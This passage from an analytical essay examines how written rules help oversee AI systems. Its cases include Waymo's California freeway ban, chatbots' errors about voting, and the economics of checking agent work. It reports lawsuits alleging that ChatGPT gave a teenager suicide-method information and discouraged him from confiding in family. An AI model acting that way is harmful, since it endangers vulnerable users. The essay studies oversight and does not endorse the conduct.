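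Waymo's statistics don't refute the DMV's objection. The company's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its comparison counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anything isn't counted. A crash rate is an outcome check, whereas the DMV objected to what the cars did along the way, which is what a trace check examines. The rule the cars broke was sound and about as clear as a traffic rule can be. They presumably had trouble recognising the closure, and better wording in the traffic code wouldn't fix that.

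Similar incidents had happened before. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that Waymo's June recall report to federal regulators listed over a dozen cases of its cars driving into freeway roadworks closed to traffic. The company had paused freeway rides in May, and it made changes and resumed them from late July. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles recorded earlier. That caution applies to Waymo's good record on city streets as well as to the freeway fix that didn't work.

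### A regulator with a permit to amend

The DMV's order is an example of a sector regulator limiting AI through an existing procedure. On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit without having to decide whether Waymo is safer than people overall. In the formula, it set N to zero for driverless freeway trips while the chance of a broken rule remained uncertain. It left the city service running, and Waymo can still test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

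To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline. An advantage of working from a written rule is that the condition is specific enough to test. However, it doesn't specify how many successful trips past roadworks would count as reliable.

The procedure also has limits. The DMV has no authority outside California, so Waymo's pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was voluntary. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the DMV's finding of "recurring incursions" despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Existing procedures had exposed the problem by June but had not solved it.

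### Wrong answers to questions with official answers

Election offices publish when people can register, where they vote and what identification they need, but chatbots still get some of this wrong. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes research for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good that had covered 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms by late October. The research found inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates, and accuracy differed substantially between platforms.

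Every platform faced the same election rules, so the differences between them must come from the systems and how the testers accessed them. The research also found significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

Many of these errors fit the second part of residual risk, following an outdated rule. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal ballot procedures and polling places vary between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election cycle. A chatbot that accurately repeats a page from the last election can still make someone miss a deadline. Outdated information doesn't explain some other mistakes. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the chatbot Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, one day after the correct date.

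ISD judged 29% of answers to general questions in English to be incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and ISD thought that 12% of all answers could seriously mislead a voter. The news site CyberScoop reported that two models' error rates fell to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. But when asked about candidates for governor, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists in 88.9% of its answers, a failure that a test looking only for false statements would miss.

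Developers can correct chatbots' errors about voting because official answers exist. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* announced a partnership with Democracy Works to display voting information when people ask for it, so that ChatGPT doesn't have to rely on whatever page it finds. Linking to the state's official election site is an even simpler safeguard, but States United Democracy Center found that chatbots did so less than half the time.

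Anyone who opens the official page can easily detect a wrong answer about voting. But voters who ask a chatbot mostly do so because they don't know the answer, and many will discover a mistake only at a closed polling station. An official text reduces unnoticed failures only if somebody compares the answers with it, so q in the formula could be close to the whole failure rate even though the field is thoroughly codified.

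### Conversations without a procedure

Election offices publish correct answers to questions about voting, but no comparable text exists for open-ended conversation. People ask ChatGPT about loneliness, medicines, their marriages and their suspicions. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it is liable for his death. In November 2025, families and users filed seven more suits alleging that the chatbot encouraged suicide or delusions.

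These are allegations, and even if courts accept every one, lawsuits can't show how often such conversations go wrong, because nobody knows how many similar conversations helped people or harmed them without anyone suing. Waymo can count crashes and divide by miles driven. Chatbot conversations are also easy to count, but there is no agreed way to recognise the harmful ones. A reply that seems kind on the first evening may be part of a harmful pattern by the thirtieth, so a check that looks at each reply separately could miss the pattern.

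Regulators couldn't step in the way the DMV did, because OpenAI didn't need a deployment permit to offer ChatGPT. There was no permit to restrict for one kind of conversation while the rest of the service continued. The families and users went to court after the alleged harm, and a court may take years to decide what the company should have done.

### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an explanation of why companies might deploy agents whose work nobody has checked. They compare two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and models learn more. The cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether the result was good, so it falls much more slowly. As the two costs separate, agents can do more and more work that people can't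 afford to check. The paper sorts work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The danger is in the Runaway Risk Zone, where a company saves money by using the agent and other people bear much of the loss when it fails. In the invented strategy agent example, an unreviewed report causes an average of $10,000 in unnoticed damage. Suppose a senior consultant could prevent all of it with an $8,000 check, which would then be worth more than it costs. If four-fifths of the damage falls on the client, the check spares the firm only $2,000 in losses, so the firm has a financial reason to skip it.

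The refund agent is in a better position, because broken rules that go unnoticed cost the retailer about 5 cents per refund, and a program that looks for them in the trace might cost a tenth of a cent. Codification can therefore move work out of the dangerous zone by letting a program do the checking instead of a person. Catalini and colleagues emphasize the biological limits of human checking, which matter less where a program can apply the rule. But the program won't catch rules that are themselves wrong, so somebody still has to pay to check those.

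The argument is a theoretical model, not a measurement of how companies behave, and the voting answers only partly fit it. They are easy to check against official pages, but chatbots still gave voters wrong answers. Who bears the loss seems to matter at least as much as how easy the answer is to check, because the voter, rather than the chatbot company, can miss the chance to vote when a chatbot gets the deadline wrong. Catalini and colleagues also allow for this, and recommend liability rules that make companies pay for more of the harm their agents do.

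The paper also predicts that there will be fewer human checkers as agents take over the junior work that trains people for that role. Experts who write down what they know also produce the material that trains their replacements, which the paper calls the Codifier's Curse. An expert who expects this has a reason to leave things out, and a company may then mistake an incomplete procedure for a complete one.

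### Does a written procedure lead people to stop checking?

A manual can make work look more predictable than it is. A manager who sees that an agent passed tests on every clause may think removing the human reviewer is an obvious saving, although the tests do little to detect wrong rules or missing cases. Hospital records in Copenhagen gave similar false reassurance about checklists that staff had only partly completed. To settle whether manuals have this effect on companies, we would need evidence that they remove review sooner, or with less justification, where procedures are written down. Two studies from 2026 come close to providing that evidence.

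Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, compared about 888,000 skill files published on GitHub with nearly 18,000 task descriptions from American occupations. Writing a skill file requires specifying the work in advance, so the researchers treat it as better evidence of delegation than a chat. The match between an occupation's tasks and published skills rose with pay among occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay among those that require a master's degree or more. What AI could technically do did not explain the decline.

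Lee and colleagues suggest one explanation is that highly paid experts do work that is hard to specify in advance. Another is that these experts have enough control over their jobs to decide how quickly anyone codifies their work. The first would support the idea that people hand over codified work sooner. But the data are skewed towards that result, because people publish skills for routines that others can reuse, while a firm's private agent for advising on mergers would not appear in the data.

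*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much work people could delegate to agents, whether or not they do so now. Two language models rated 18,796 tasks, and a person's blind ratings of 300 tasks agreed well with theirs. Across 146 countries, weighted by employment, people spent 35.2% of their working time on tasks they could at least partly delegate, but only 2.5% on tasks they could delegate completely. Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were most often rated fully delegable.

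For the other 32.7%, a person still has to do an essential step or review the work before anyone uses it. The "35% delegable" estimate depends on these reviewers, so it does not justify removing them. The study also records accountability as a barrier to full delegation, meaning that law, a licence or liability requires a person to perform or sign the work. A radiologist, for instance, has to read the images and sign the report even if a model drafts it. Many of the most codified professions have requirements like this, so the institutions that write procedures can also keep a human reviewer in place.

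Neither study observed whether anyone reduced review after writing a procedure, so the claim that codification makes people overconfident is plausible but unproven. ChatGPT is a clear counterexample to any simple version of that claim. Open-ended conversation is among the least codified things an AI model does, yet ordinarily nobody reviews a reply before the user reads it. Low prices and instant answers were enough to remove the reviewer, even though no written procedure gave people confidence in the replies.

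Waymo removed the specialists from its cars before it carried passengers on California's freeways, and a year later only its cars with specialists could drive there. The written rules didn't prevent the company from removing human supervision too early, if it did, but they gave the DMV a definite violation to point to when it required people back behind the wheel.
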